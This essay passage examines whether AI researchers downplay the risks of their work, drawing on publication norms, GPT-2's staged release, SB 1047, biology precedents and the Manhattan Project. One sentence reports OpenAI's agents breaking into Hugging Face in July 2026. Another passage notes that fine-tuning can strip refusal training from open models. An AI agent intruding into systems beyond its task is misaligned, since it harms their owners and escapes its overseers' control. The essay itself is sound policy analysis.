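Birhane and colleagues' sample included papers on swapping faces and synthesising video. By the beginning of 2018, newspapers had reported that people were using such techniques to put actresses' faces into pornography. None of the researchers who published after that mentioned the problem, though they could not say that nobody had foreseen it. They also contributed directly, since the abuse consisted of using their method to do what it was designed to do, on someone who had not agreed. They had little control over strangers who copied the method, and whether they should have held back their code is a question about open publication. But they could easily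 have added a sentence of warning, and the argument that one paper makes little difference does not excuse leaving it out.

When the organisers asked in 2020, researchers doing similar work wrote about fake videos without much apparent difficulty. They had probably known about the danger all along but had not thought a technical paper was the place to discuss it. Leaving it out was a failure of responsibility, but it is poor evidence that they had defensively persuaded themselves there was no danger.

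Blaming the user can also fail when the user means no harm. Dent (2018), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, describes a 2016 crash that killed a man using a Tesla's driver assistance in conditions it was not designed for. One American agency found no safety defect, which implied that the driver was responsible. Another found that the car should not have let him use the system that way. Dent concludes that researchers cannot do much about a determined criminal, but should ask how a well-meaning person might go wrong.

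Catastrophic risk is harder to foresee than either of these, but a researcher who tells a survey that AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity has foreseen it in a general way. If she classifies images of crops, she can fairly say that she does not see how her own work would contribute. A colleague who trains agents to work for days without supervision would find that harder to say after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

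## Open publication and the resistance to limits on it

The researchers who published face-swapping methods could have withheld their code. Few ML researchers would have considered doing so, because sharing work is normal in their field and many are proud of it. If they see sharing as part of being a good scientist, a warning that publication is dangerous criticizes something they consider a virtue. Researchers might well react defensively to such warnings, although there are also sound reasons to resist limits on publication.

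### Why researchers value openness

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) that scientific findings belong to the whole community, a norm he called "communism". A discoverer keeps only the recognition, and has to publish to get it. Merton thought scientists obey such norms partly because the norms work and partly because scientists believe the norms are right, so they disapprove of secrecy even in someone who gains nothing by it. He quotes Aldous Huxley, who felt that Henry Cavendish was "selfish and anti-social" for leaving important discoveries unpublished.

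Open research has long been the default in computer science (Huang, 2024), and ML researchers have fought for it. In 2001, the editorial board of the field's main journal resigned to start a free one (The Next Web, *Here’s why thousands of AI researchers will boycott a science journal*, 2018). When Springer Nature announced a new subscription journal, about 3,000 people, mostly academic computer scientists, pledged not to write, review or edit for it (Price, *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal*, 2018). Thomas Dietterich, who later refused to take the Berkeley survey, said the aim was to lower barriers for scientists with little money.

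Toby Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021 for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford. The thesis describes how researchers routinely post a free preprint, present the paper at a conference, compare their system with others on standard tests, and upload the code and often the trained model. Employers look for first-author papers at the leading conferences. Being unable to publish would therefore hurt a PhD student's job prospects as well as conflict with her ideals, which makes it hard to tell professional identity from self-interest. But identity clearly plays a part for some researchers. One at the Allen Institute for AI wrote in the newsletter Interconnects that the reasoning for open-source models "feels innate to my work".

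Merton was writing about findings. A trained model is a finding, but it is also working software that anyone can download and use once it is published. Shevlane remarks that such systems circulate with a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because researchers treat them as scientific results rather than possible hazards.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI broke with this custom on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word on eight million web pages. It published a paper and a version 8% the size of the full model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam and abuse in bulk. The company wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, and that some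 researchers could reproduce the model.

OpenAI's staff also wanted to set a precedent. One told Shevlane that the field had to start changing its habits while the idea still seemed like a joke, or it would not be ready when the danger was serious. The company released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

Academics who worked on language mostly disliked the decision. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reports two common complaints: that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was only after publicity. One researcher pointed out on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by just 0.8, and added, "So it's dangerous now." Others told Shevlane that governments should deal with misuse, or that anyone with enough computing power would soon copy the model.

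Some of the critics worried about the field's reputation. They complained that OpenAI had briefed journalists before talking to academics, and that reporters cannot resist a story about frightening AI. Shevlane also quotes a researcher who compared overstating AI's abilities to running up a credit card debt that the industry would have to repay. A PhD student at Cambridge said that researchers have one quiet conversation about AI risk among themselves and another in public. These remarks are some of the best evidence that concern for the field affects what researchers say, but they are not evidence that researchers privately underestimate the danger, and if the student is right, some may not.

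Academics also resented what they took to be a boast. Many already felt that companies got too much credit for advances in AI, and anyone who calls their own model dangerously capable is also calling it a breakthrough. Researchers can be annoyed by the boast without having any view about the risk.

Two of Shevlane's interviewees gave more extreme answers. He asked a senior researcher at a large company what they would do if they had trained a model they thought would harm the world on balance. The researcher could not think of such a case, because they believed knowledge is good in the end. That looks defensive, since it rules out harmful models before anyone has examined one. A PhD student in Canada said almost the reverse, "I know that everything I do is going to be pretty harmful." The student carried on because they thought somebody else would do the work otherwise, which is a form of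 moral disengagement that doesn't deny the harm.

### What each side took from it

In August 2019, OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several organisations had copied its caution. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, for example, built a similar model called Grover in about two months, kept the largest version off the internet and gave it to researchers who asked by e-mail. But graduate students at Brown University who wanted to study GPT-2 could not get access, so they built their own version and released it.

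Critics who had predicted that the model would be copied quickly were partly right. Shevlane estimates that training a copy cost $25,000 to $50,000, and that the staged release delayed malicious users by about four to seven months. But copying was not trivial, and in *Addendum*, someone who had trained a model of the same size admits that it performed significantly worse than the original.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers in a Cornell study had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

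People drew different lessons from OpenAI's gradual release of the model. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI was a member, called it a useful experiment in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, thought withholding the model had slowed work on countermeasures more than it had slowed copying. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had followed OpenAI's example with Grover, approved of the gradual release but questioned the fanfare.

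Both sides can cite the lack of misuse as support. GPT-2 may never have been dangerous, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. Nobody can tell which, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-2 all at once.

### The case for openness

The case for releasing models openly has four main premises. The first is that scientists can trust a result only if others can repeat it. Hugh Zhang, then at Stanford, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that even if OpenAI was honest, other laboratories might not be, and outsiders would need the code to catch them. A company could instead show its model to a few researchers, but it would then be choosing who checked its claims.

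Openness also lets outsiders look for faults and build defences. Grover's lead author told Shevlane that the biggest danger lay in not releasing such models, because researchers who could not study them would have no defence when an adversary built one. This is a good argument for giving researchers access to models, but that does not require releasing them to everyone. On this view, OpenAI's mistake was to give researchers too little access. It gave the Grover team only a restricted demonstration of a smaller version, so they built their own model.

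Defenders of openness also assume that it prevents a few companies from controlling AI. If only three companies have good models, those companies decide who may use them and at what price. *Open for Business* (2023) argues that "open" is often more of an aspiration or a marketing term than a technical description, and that companies apply it to very different products. Openness reduces the power of large companies without removing it, since a university can download a free model and run it without anyone's permission but still cannot afford to train the next one.

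The last premise is that a new model adds little to the risk from what people can already do. Spammers had cheap human writers long before GPT-2. Hugh Zhang also thought that deceptive technologies lose much of their power once the public knows about them, as happened with Photoshop. He did not extend this to destructive technologies such as engineered viruses, which he thought nobody should make easily accessible. His argument was reasonable for fake news in 2019, but it does not justify releasing a model that could help somebody make a virus.

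### The case for limits

The simplest argument for limits is that nobody can undo a release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct it, watch for misuse or withdraw it. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the company can do none of these things. Many researchers regard switching a model off as the obvious remedy for dangerous AI, but the company could not do that either. A company that wrongly withholds a model can still release it later, although people lose the benefits in the meantime.

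Users can also remove the safeguards from an open model. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

Finally, attackers may gain more from a release than defenders, because detecting fake text requires high accuracy and producing it does not. OpenAI built a detector that was about 95% accurate at recognising GPT-2's writing. If a website receives a million articles, 1% of them fake, a detector that is 95% accurate on both fake and genuine articles will catch 9,500 fakes but also flag 49,500 genuine articles. Only about 16% of the articles it flags will be fake.

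The balance between the benefits and harms of publishing depends on the danger. Publishing a software flaw often helps the defenders, because the maker can repair millions of computers within days. No one can protect millions of people that quickly if somebody publishes the recipe for a virus. When Shevlane compared releasing models to handing out machine guns, Grover's lead author agreed that not everybody should have one, but thought researchers should.

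Some of the objections to withholding GPT-2 would be worth answering even if no researcher's identity depended on openness.

| Objection | Would it stand if nobody's identity were involved? |
|---|---|
| Others will soon copy the model | Yes, though a delay of some months may still be useful |
| Outsiders need the model to build defences | Yes, but it supports access for researchers more than release to everyone |
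| Secrecy gives a few companies too much power | Yes |
| The model adds little to existing tools | Yes, and researchers can test it for each model |
| OpenAI only wants publicity | It is a reason to distrust OpenAI's word, but not a reason to think the model safe |
| Frightening stories damage the field | Only as advice on how to talk to journalists |
| Knowledge always does good | No, because there are clear exceptions |
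| Scientists have always shared their work | Only where sharing still has the benefits that justified the custom |

The first four are substantive objections, although a researcher whose career depends on openness will probably think of them sooner than a stranger would.

### What 524 researchers thought

The people who complained about GPT-2 on Twitter may not have been typical. In September and October 2019, before OpenAI released the full model, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They invited 3,030 people, and 524 (17%) responded.

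In one survey, 373 people were asked whether institutions that do ML research should practise "pre-publication review" of work with some chance of doing harm. This meant a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication for at least an hour, with the senior authors present and the option of leaving parts of the work unpublished. Of the respondents, 20% strongly agreed, 39% somewhat agreed, 19% somewhat disagreed, 14% strongly disagreed and 6% did not know.

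In the same survey, 84% said that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said this of the trained model. The model, which OpenAI had withheld, was what respondents insisted on least. Most still thought that researchers should at least be encouraged to share their models, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between universities and companies.

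Judging by these answers, ML researchers do not uniformly resist limits on publication. But it is easy to support review of other people's work, and many ML researchers think their own is too theoretical to do harm. An hour's discussion among the authors is also a mild limit, since they could still decide to publish everything. People who knew more about AI safety were more likely to support review, although, as in Field's survey, it is unclear whether the knowledge or the caution came first. Highly cited researchers were less likely to reply, as in the Berkeley survey.

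### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers of these models would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune that the bill would harm universities and open-source software. She feared that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might later shut down. But legislators had already amended the bill so that the shutdown rule did not apply to copies outside the developer's control. The bill also would not have regulated ordinary academic work directly. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and no university was spending that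 much. In the final version, a researcher who adapted somebody else's model would have become responsible for it only after spending at least $10 million.

Li's better argument was that academics depend on models that companies give away, such as Meta's Llama. Meta might stop giving them away if California could sue it over what other people did with them, especially since those people can remove the safeguards. Nobody knew how likely Meta was to stop. The largest Llama model of that summer took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which was below the threshold, but a successor could easily have exceeded it. The objection identifies a real drawback, and someone with no attachment to open research could make it.

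Ng and LeCun also opposed the bill, while Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it. All of them had built careers on published research, so attachment to openness alone cannot explain who took which side. Money may have influenced some of them. Li, for example, had recently founded World Labs, whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned against the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous, so the prediction about open research was never tested.

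### How biologists accepted limits

Physicists kept some of their work on nuclear fission secret in 1939 and 1940, as a world war began. Biologists have argued about limits on their research in peacetime. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. For some experiments they required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

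Asilomar is evidence that scientists can restrain their own research even when their careers depend on it. Their motives were partly selfish, since many hoped that self-regulation would keep politicians from regulating them. But they restricted experiments, not publication, so they did not have to give up Merton's norm. Their rules were also easier to enforce than limits on open AI models would be. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, but a programmer can adapt an open model at home without a grant.

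The dispute over H5N1 bird flu is a closer comparison. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In December an American advisory board asked the journals Science and Nature to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The next month, flu researchers announced a pause in such experiments that lasted a year. Officials found no practical way to give the details only to people who needed them. In March 2012 the board approved revised versions of both papers, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and the journals published them. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before publication, which he did under protest.

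Those who wanted to publish argued that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds, and that secrecy would not stop a determined attacker. ML researchers made similar arguments about GPT-2. If virologists also resist secrecy, ML researchers may resist it because they are scientists, and their resistance may have little to do with AI's reputation.

### Secrecy for safety and for profit

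By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it no longer disclosed even the size of its best model. In its report, OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Schmidt (2023), in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, called the paragraph giving these reasons ridiculous. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected that to change.

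Openness can also serve a company's interests. In a 2016 e-mail to Elon Musk, Sutskever defended sharing OpenAI's research in the short term because it helped with recruitment. In an October 2022 e-mail, Sam Altman, the chief executive, told the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding (Willison, 2026). In early 2025, asked about releasing model weights, Altman wrote that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" (Willison, 2025). The company released two open-weight models that August.

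By late 2026, the strongest open-weight models were mostly Chinese and only months behind the best closed ones. Willison was running one of them, Qwen 3.8, on a laptop. If a rival will release something similar within months, a company that withholds an ordinary model gains about as much time as OpenAI did with GPT-2. That could be long enough to repair some software, but hardly long enough to prepare a society for a new weapon.

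Frontier laboratories were also withholding their most powerful models. The employees who spoke to Axios in November feared that these models were too unsafe to release, which is a reason to take the safety motive seriously. But a laboratory can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, so withholding it may also benefit the laboratory commercially.

What a company hides makes it easier to tell whether it is motivated by safety or commercial interest. Concern for safety is a good reason to withhold a dangerous model's weights, but also to let independent experts test the model and to publish its failures. A company protecting its commercial interest has reason to hide anything that would help a competitor, however harmless, while selling access to as many customers as possible. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4 looks more commercial, since the company withheld the model's size, which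 is of little use to a spammer. Amodei's promise to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic looks more like concern for safety, if the company keeps it.

Secrecy also makes it harder for academics to judge the danger. A professor who doubts that the newest models are hard to control cannot examine them and must rely on the word of companies whose motives she may distrust. She may remain sceptical for that reason, even if the warnings are true and she has no professional pride at stake.

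## The physicists who built the atomic bomb

In 1939 a few physicists realised that their research might lead to a bomb that could destroy a city. Like most ML researchers, they published openly and considered their science good. If scientists tend to play down a danger that threatens their professional identity, these physicists had reason to do so. They left letters, secret memos and the results of a vote, so the evidence about them depends less on memory than Bengio's account of himself does.

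### Ten per cent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 while crossing a street in London. A neutron would break up an atom, releasing more neutrons that would break up more atoms. Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist in Britain, had just said that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Szilard applied for a patent but could not find an element that would sustain the reaction. He recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he gave up and, in December 1938, asked the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he heard that Otto Hahn had split uranium in Berlin, and he hurriedly asked for it back.

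Szilard was by then in New York. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to tell Enrico Fermi that the possibility of a chain reaction should stay secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility that splitting uranium released neutrons. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor told him he had a 10% chance of dying of pneumonia.

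Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Bengio uses their disagreement to illustrate a point he credits to Allan Dafoe, that caution means different things in scientific inquiry and in decision-making. A cautious scientist does not announce a chain reaction on a 10% chance, but a cautious government prepares for one. Two people can agree on the 10% and still act differently, so the story is poor evidence that Fermi underestimated the danger.

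Fermi also tested his estimate straight away. He had thought of the chain reaction independently and was already building an experiment. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor to rent a gram of radium, and he and Walter Zinn found the neutrons in one afternoon, on 3 March 1939. Fermi borrowed their neutron source, got the same result, and accepted it. He had also accepted the discovery of fission, though it was more awkward for him. He had just won a Nobel Prize partly for making new elements, and some of these turned out to be fragments of split uranium.

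Fermi does not look defensive in this story, but a physicist in 1939 had reasons to hope for a chain reaction as well as to fear one. It would be a great discovery and perhaps a source of energy. The story also comes from Szilard, who told it years later and whom it presents favorably.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, suggesting that physicists in England, France and America discuss chain reactions privately and publish nothing if one seemed possible. After the March experiments, both Columbia teams sent papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay publication. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, wanted to withhold the papers indefinitely. Fermi wanted to publish, but agreed to follow the majority because "after all this is a democracy".

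Before they could act on this, they learned that Joliot's team had sent its own results to *Nature*. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a history from the US Department of Energy, blames the collapse of self-censorship largely on Joliot's refusal to cooperate. Fermi now insisted that secrecy was pointless. Szilard thought Joliot would give in if the Americans held out, because they would know his results and he would not know theirs. George Pegram, head of the Columbia department, decided to publish everything. According to Szilard, Pegram did so partly because Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew the results, and Rabi assumed they had leaked. In fact, Szilard had told the man in confidence.

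Fermi argued that others would publish anyway, and researchers later made the same argument about GPT-2. It was a good argument once Joliot had published, and Fermi could make it without thinking a bomb impossible. Physicists accepted secrecy in 1940, after the war had begun. That year Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that graphite was suitable for a reactor. The secrecy may have slowed German physicists, who had measured impure graphite, rejected it and relied on scarce heavy water instead.

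Szilard also took a very different precaution in the summer of 1939, when he drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. Albert Einstein signed it, and it helped to start the American bomb project. Szilard took the danger more seriously than any other physicist, and he had concluded that his side must not be second to build the bomb. Many people at frontier AI laboratories have reached a similar conclusion about AI.

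### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer met with several other theorists at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller was already interested in a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would make light atoms fuse and release much more energy. He asked whether the same heat could fuse the nitrogen in the air. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the explosion might spread around the world.

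Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel by train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men discussed it at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and decided that they needed experiments to be sure. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion in stars, did some calculations. He told Horgan in a 1991 interview that he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and that Teller was quickly convinced (*Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, Horgan, 2023).

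Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret report in 1946. Burning can spread only if it releases energy faster than the energy escapes. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, but they also heat the electrons around them, and hot electrons give off X-rays. These pass straight through the air and carry the energy away. At each temperature the physicists calculated

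safety factor = energy lost per second / energy released per second.

If the safety factor is above 1, the burning dies out. Wherever the physics was uncertain, the physicists assumed the most dangerous case, for example that every fusion released the largest possible amount of energy, 17.7 million electronvolts. The safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it fell to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, which they found disquieting.

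No bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The hot region would have to be a sphere about 57 metres in radius, because the particles from each fusion would escape a smaller one before heating the air. Such a sphere contains about 3 × 10³¹ nitrogen nuclei, and each would need about 15 MeV, or roughly 5 × 10³² MeV in total. Splitting every atom in a kilogram of plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so the bomb would have to split about a million kilograms, whereas the first atomic bomb split about one.

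It is less clear how certain the physicists were when they tested that bomb in New Mexico in July 1945. Bethe told Horgan that the idea never crossed his mind at the test, and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes him as saying that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". But Bethe's calculations had not reassured Compton, who apparently never saw them. In 1959 Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he had approved the test after putting the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, that is about 770 expected deaths. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments Horgan prints, suspects that Bethe had grown sick of the subject and made it sound more settled than it had been.

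Scientists kept checking whether a bomb could start a runaway reaction. Before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked another group to redo the work from first principles, and in the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to take the missing measurements. These showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. In the 1970s, scientists at Livermore calculated that a runaway reaction in the oceans would require 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as seawater contains and a bomb of 200 million megatons.

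The physicists examined a claim that their own work could kill everyone, and they made assumptions that favoured the claim. Teller raised it even though it threatened the hydrogen bomb, his favourite project. This case is evidence against the view that builders cannot face such a question. But it is easier to be open-minded about something an expert can calculate in a few days, and the answer allowed the physicists to carry on. Nobody knows what they would have done if the safety factor had come out at 0.9. They also kept the question to themselves, and the Oak Ridge experimenters did not learn at the time what their measurements were for.

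### When Germany was no longer a reason

Many of the physicists had joined the project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. According to the Federation of American Scientists, British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not, but they made little effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they were told.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had come to Los Alamos, Oppenheimer's laboratory in New Mexico, to deter Hitler. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, said over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up their bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave. Intelligence officers produced a thick file accusing him of spying. They conceded that it was worthless but forbade him to tell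 anyone why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, officially because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

A committee of seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) said that scientists had once been able to "disclaim direct responsibility" for the uses of their discoveries, but could no longer do so because this danger was so much greater. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that dropping it on Japan without warning would make it very hard to persuade anyone to ban such weapons afterwards, and that if an arms race was unavoidable, it was better to delay it.

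Franck and his colleagues thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years later. But they underestimated the bomb they were warning about, probably because they did not know the details of the work at Los Alamos. They guessed that in ten years a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT, and the first American bomb, tested five weeks after their report, was about that powerful.

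The government's scientific advisory panel, made up of Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Fermi, disagreed with them. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, dated 16 June 1945, the panel wrote that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). It added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political, social and military problems, although it had just given advice on one. The disclaimer was modest, but it could also help scientists avoid answering for the decision.

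In July, the chemist Farrington Daniels polled scientists at the Chicago laboratory. About two-thirds of the academic staff he approached voted, and he reported 150 votes in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945).

| Option, shortened | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
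| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Make a public demonstration but do not use the bomb militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Only 19 people chose an option that ruled out military use, but 124 wanted a demonstration of some kind. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan," could mean exploding the bomb over an empty bay or over a naval base full of people. The vote still shows that most of these scientists neither opposed all use of the bomb nor wanted to leave the matter entirely to the generals.

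The day after the desert test, Szilard and 69 co-signers asked Harry Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them (*A Petition to the President of the United States*, 1945). Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed. Truman probably did not see the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often noted when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the document online, concludes that the lists were for retaliation.

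### Why most of them stayed

Rotblat asked colleagues, some of them many years later, why they had not left the project too. Most often, they said they wanted to know whether the theory would work and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all these people a minority with a conscience. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Rotblat, who had himself left, gives no count to support this harsh judgment.

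Oppenheimer gave a similar explanation at the 1954 hearing on his security clearance. When scientists see something "technically sweet", he said, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it works. He was talking mainly about the hydrogen bomb. He had opposed a crash programme to build one in 1949 but became less opposed in 1951, when Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, which made the weapon more likely to work but no less terrible. Hinton was echoing this testimony when he told Bostrom that the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

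Momentum also kept the work going. Robert Wilson, who led a division at Los Alamos, organised a meeting there about the bomb's effect on civilisation. He later regretted not stopping when Germany surrendered, and said the idea of leaving had not occurred to him. The laboratory was busier than ever that summer as it prepared for the test.

Secrecy and the division of labour made it harder to object. Groves wanted everyone to know only their own job, and Truthout's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* describes how Oppenheimer and others resisted because they thought science could not work that way. They won considerable openness inside Los Alamos. But most of the tens of thousands of people at the uranium and plutonium plants did not know what they were making, so they had no need to deny its danger. The physicists who did know could still reflect that they were each responsible for only a small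 part of the bomb.

The organised protest came mainly from Chicago, where the laboratory had finished most of its share of the work. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest recalls meetings about the political consequences of atomic energy there and at Oak Ridge, where he signed the petition. Professional identity doesn't explain well why Chicago protested more than Los Alamos, since both were full of physicists proud of their field. People in Chicago had more time to think, while those at Los Alamos were weeks away from finding out whether the device would work.

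### After Hiroshima

In a 1947 lecture, Oppenheimer said the physicists had "known sin". Some colleagues resented the remark, and some, including John von Neumann, mocked it. Ernest Lawrence, who had sat with Oppenheimer on the advisory panel, said that physics had not caused him to know sin. Many veterans of the project believed the bomb had ended the war and saved more lives than it took, in which case they had little to feel guilty about.

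Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos in his twenties, was convinced of the danger but felt little responsibility for it. In his memoirs he describes sitting in a New York restaurant after the war, working out how much of the city a bomb would destroy. He saw people building a bridge and thought they were crazy, because he expected everything to be in ruins soon. He also credits von Neumann with teaching him that he didn't have to be responsible for the world he was in, and says this made him a very happy man.

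Other physicists went into politics. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) studies the Atomic Scientists' Movement, mostly former workers on the bomb who organised through groups such as the Federation of American Scientists and the Atomic Scientists of Chicago. They helped defeat a bill that would have given the military a large role in controlling atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission instead. They were less successful abroad. The United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and the arms race went ahead. Rotblat moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament.

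These physicists did not have to play down the bomb to protect their own interests. It had made them famous and brought their field enormous government funding, and the more frightening it seemed, the more important they were. They were right about the bomb's power and right that other countries would soon have it, though a cynic could have accused them of warning out of self-interest, as people now accuse AI executives who warn about their products.

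### How far the parallel holds

The physicists rarely denied that the bomb would be terribly destructive. They disagreed about whether to publish their research, whether to continue without a German rival, how to use the bomb, and who should decide. Their history is therefore much better evidence that scientists deflect responsibility than that they deny risk. Feynman, the advisory panel and the majority Rotblat complained about could all leave the decision to someone else without lowering their estimate of what the bomb could do.

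German scientists may be an exception. According to FAS, they quietly agreed to play down the chances of a bomb so that they would not have to give one to Hitler, which would mean they understated a danger in order to prevent it. Many historians doubt this, partly because secret recordings of captured German physicists show them astonished by the news of Hiroshima. The story may be a flattering one that some of them told afterwards.

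The parallel between ML researchers and the physicists is weakened by the fact that the bomb was designed as a weapon. A physicist at Los Alamos could not reassure himself that it was harmless, because a harmless bomb would have been a failure. An ML researcher can believe that her system will only help people, and she may be right. Since denial is a much easier defence for her, the physicists' candour about the bomb's power is weak evidence that ML researchers are equally candid about AI.

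The physicists also shared a theory, so Bethe could answer Teller's question with a calculation that Teller accepted. Nobody has a formula for the chance that people will lose control of a superhuman machine. A researcher can hold an estimate that is too low or too high for years without anyone being able to prove her wrong. This leaves more room for both wishful thinking and honest disagreement in AI than there was in nuclear physics.

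The government ran the bomb project during a world war, and scientists who deferred to the president were deferring to someone with a real right to decide. Employees of AI companies have no equivalent authority to defer to. The physicists were also less free to speak. The Franck Report carried a warning about the Espionage Act, and Rotblat could not explain himself to his friends, so the silence of other physicists is poor evidence that they did not care. AI company employees can speak more freely. Jacob Coxon, for example, could tell the public why he was leaving Anthropic.

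People on several sides of the AI debate used the comparison in 2026. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement on tools for slowing AI, was conditional like Szilard's petition, but it was public. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one signer at OpenAI, Leo Gao, comparing an explosion of machine intelligence to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". Another, Alex Zhao, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project in his comment on the statement, writing that its scientists had thought they might ignite the atmosphere and ran the test anyway. He left out their calculation of whether that could happen. A closer parallel to his fear would be a laboratory that released an AI system without being able to calculate the risk.

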